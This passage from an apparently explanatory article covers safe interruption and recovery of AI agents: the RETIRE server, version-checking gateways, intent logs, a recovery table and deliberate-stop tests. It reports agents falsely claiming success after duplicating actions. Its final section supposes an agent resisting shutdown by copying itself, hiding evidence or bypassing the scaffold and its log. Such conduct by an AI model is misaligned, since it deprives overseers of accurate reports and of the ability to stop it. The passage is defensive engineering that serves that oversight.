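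Zhang and colleagues also replayed the timing of real interruptions to coding agents, using the busiest two minutes from a month of records. Those two minutes contained 24 interruptions to three tasks, and the replay was run three times. With RETIRE, the final version of each task produced output in all nine cases. With the ordinary server, it did so in only three, because the server was still busy with abandoned requests. Most users would see a smaller benefit, since few interruptions happen at such busy times. RETIRE was about as fast as an ordinary server that still had all the reusable calculations in memory.

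RETIRE controls only the model's server. If the old version has already sent a card charge to a payment service, the charge can still go through. A scaffold could apply the same principle to tools by sending every tool call through a gateway that checks the run's version number. Suppose run 7 freezes and an operator starts run 8 to replace it. If run 7 resumes an hour later and tries to charge the customer, the gateway would reject the request.

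The clean-up code needs its own credentials so that it still works after an operator revokes the agent's. Those credentials should allow only what the clean-up requires. For example, code that reverses a charge needs permission to issue refunds for this job, but not to make new charges.

### The four-step job, solved

The upgrade job can now recover from a stop at any point. The agent charges the customer, opens a ticket, deploys the update and sends a confirmation email. The scaffold keeps an intent log and holds the email until the other steps are complete.

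Suppose the payment service accepts idempotency keys. The ticket system doesn't, but staff can search it by order number. The deployment service installs whichever version of the software is requested, so requesting the same version twice does no harm. The mail service doesn't accept keys either, but its Sent folder is searchable.

After a stop, the recovery code first invalidates the old run's version number. It then checks that the customer still wants the upgrade and that the job didn't cause the problem. If both checks pass, it finishes the job according to the table. "Not sent" includes actions that the scaffold had logged but not yet marked as sent.

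| State of the log | Recovery action | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| Charge not sent | Start the job | Every step happens once |
| Charge sent, no result | Send the charge again with its saved key | One charge, then the remaining steps |
| Charge done, ticket not sent | Open the ticket | No second charge |
| Ticket sent, no result | Search by order number, wait and search again, then open a ticket if none exists | Usually one ticket, occasionally two |
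| Ticket done, deployment not sent | Deploy the update | No second charge or ticket |
| Deployment sent, no result | Check the installed version and request the same one again if it is missing | The customer has the right version |
| Deployment done, email not sent | Release the email | One confirmation |
| Email sent, no result | Check the Sent folder after a wait, then send the email if it isn't there | Usually one confirmation, occasionally two |
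| Email done | Mark the job as finished | Nothing happens twice |

The ticket and confirmation rows can still end in a duplicate, because a delayed request may take effect after the last search. The scaffold could ask a person instead, but a duplicate there does so little harm that it probably isn't worth delaying the job. A duplicate would be serious only for the charge, which has a key.

If the customer has cancelled, the recovery code undoes the steps in reverse order. It discards the email if it hasn't been sent, removes the update, closes the ticket with a note and refunds the charge. If the email has already gone out, the code can only send another one explaining the cancellation.

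When a charge's status is unknown, the recovery code shouldn't skip the refund just because it finds no charge. A delayed request could still charge the customer afterwards. The code should first check the status of the charge's key with the payment service, or have the service cancel the key. If the service can't do either, the code can send the charge again with the same key and then refund it. The customer will see two entries on the statement but won't lose any money.

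A stop can also interrupt the clean-up, so the refund and the other compensations need their own log entries, and the refund needs its own key. Otherwise, a crash during the clean-up could lead to two refunds.

### Testing with deliberate stops

A recovery table needs to be tested. Mohammadi and colleagues tested part of Atomix by killing the program at four points around an action: before it saved the intent, between saving the intent and acting, between acting and recording the result, and after recording the result. They ran 50 trials at each point and found no duplicate actions. When the program was killed before acting, the action was missing every time, so the recovery code would still have to carry it out. The tests used a database on the same machine, which is much easier to check than another company's payment service.

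The same approach works for the upgrade job, with one more point added for a request that is still on its way when the scaffold dies. Five points in each of four steps make 20 tests. A full test plan could go as follows:

1. Set up test versions of the four services that keep their own record of every charge, ticket, deployment and email.
2. Run the job without any stops to make sure that the safeguards don't block normal work.
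3. Kill the scaffold from outside at each of the 20 points, start the recovery code, and compare the services' records with the table.
4. Repeat the tests, but kill the recovery code partway through and start it again.
5. Repeat them with a cancelled order, and check that the customer gets back exactly what they paid.
6. Let an old run wake up after the recovery has started, and check that the gateway rejects its requests.
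7. Send an ordinary stop request at each point, and check that the job reaches its next stopping point and starts nothing new.

The delayed requests in the third test should arrive at different times, including after the recovery code has finished checking. Tests in which every request either fails or succeeds immediately would miss the duplicates that Li often found.

The services' records are important because the agents in Li's experiments usually reported success even after duplicating an action. Clean-up code can also report success when it has failed. Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately made some compensations fail in 600 trials. Atomix correctly identified every incomplete clean-up, but when they turned off the part that tracks failures, it reported 36 incomplete clean-ups as clean.

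Developers should also kill the scaffold at random moments, because the 20 chosen points cover only the dangers they have thought of. Even if n random stops cause no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n (the upper 95 percent confidence limit), or about 1 percent after 300 stops.

Changes to the job or its tools can break recovery, so the tests need to run again after each change. They can run automatically because they use simulated services and need no human judgement.

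### Would a gentle stop give a harmful agent more time?

However, if an agent is deleting files or attacking another company's systems, waiting for a clean stopping point gives it time to do more damage. An agent that acts to avoid shutdown could also use advance warning to copy itself or hide evidence.

This is a good argument against letting the agent manage its own shutdown. But a gentle stop doesn't have to give the model another turn. The scaffold can first block all new tool calls and discard the model's output, as RETIRE does. It then waits only for actions already in progress, such as a file write, to finish. The model can't use that time to start anything new, as long as all its actions go through the scaffold.

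A gentle stop also needs a time limit. Suppose the scaffold allows ten seconds and then kills everything still running. A database update will probably finish, but a three-minute deployment won't. The log will have a start entry for the deployment but no result, so the recovery code can check it later. The deadline can be short because the system can recover from a hard stop. The gentle stop just leaves fewer unfinished actions for someone to sort out.

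Even ten seconds is too long if the action in progress is itself harmful, such as copying customers' records to a stranger's server. The system therefore needs a way to skip the waiting period.

Separate code should do the clean-up, since a harmful agent can't be trusted to undo its own work. This code has to rely on the log, so the agent must not be able to edit the log. The log also won't include anything the agent did by going around the scaffold. If an agent has found a way around it, the operator should assume the log is incomplete and have someone investigate.

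Undoing everything at once could also destroy evidence, because the files an agent created may be the only sign of what it was trying to do. When the agent is under suspicion, the operator should save copies of its files and history before cleaning up. Urgent repairs, such as cancelling a payment that hasn't settled, can go ahead in the meantime.
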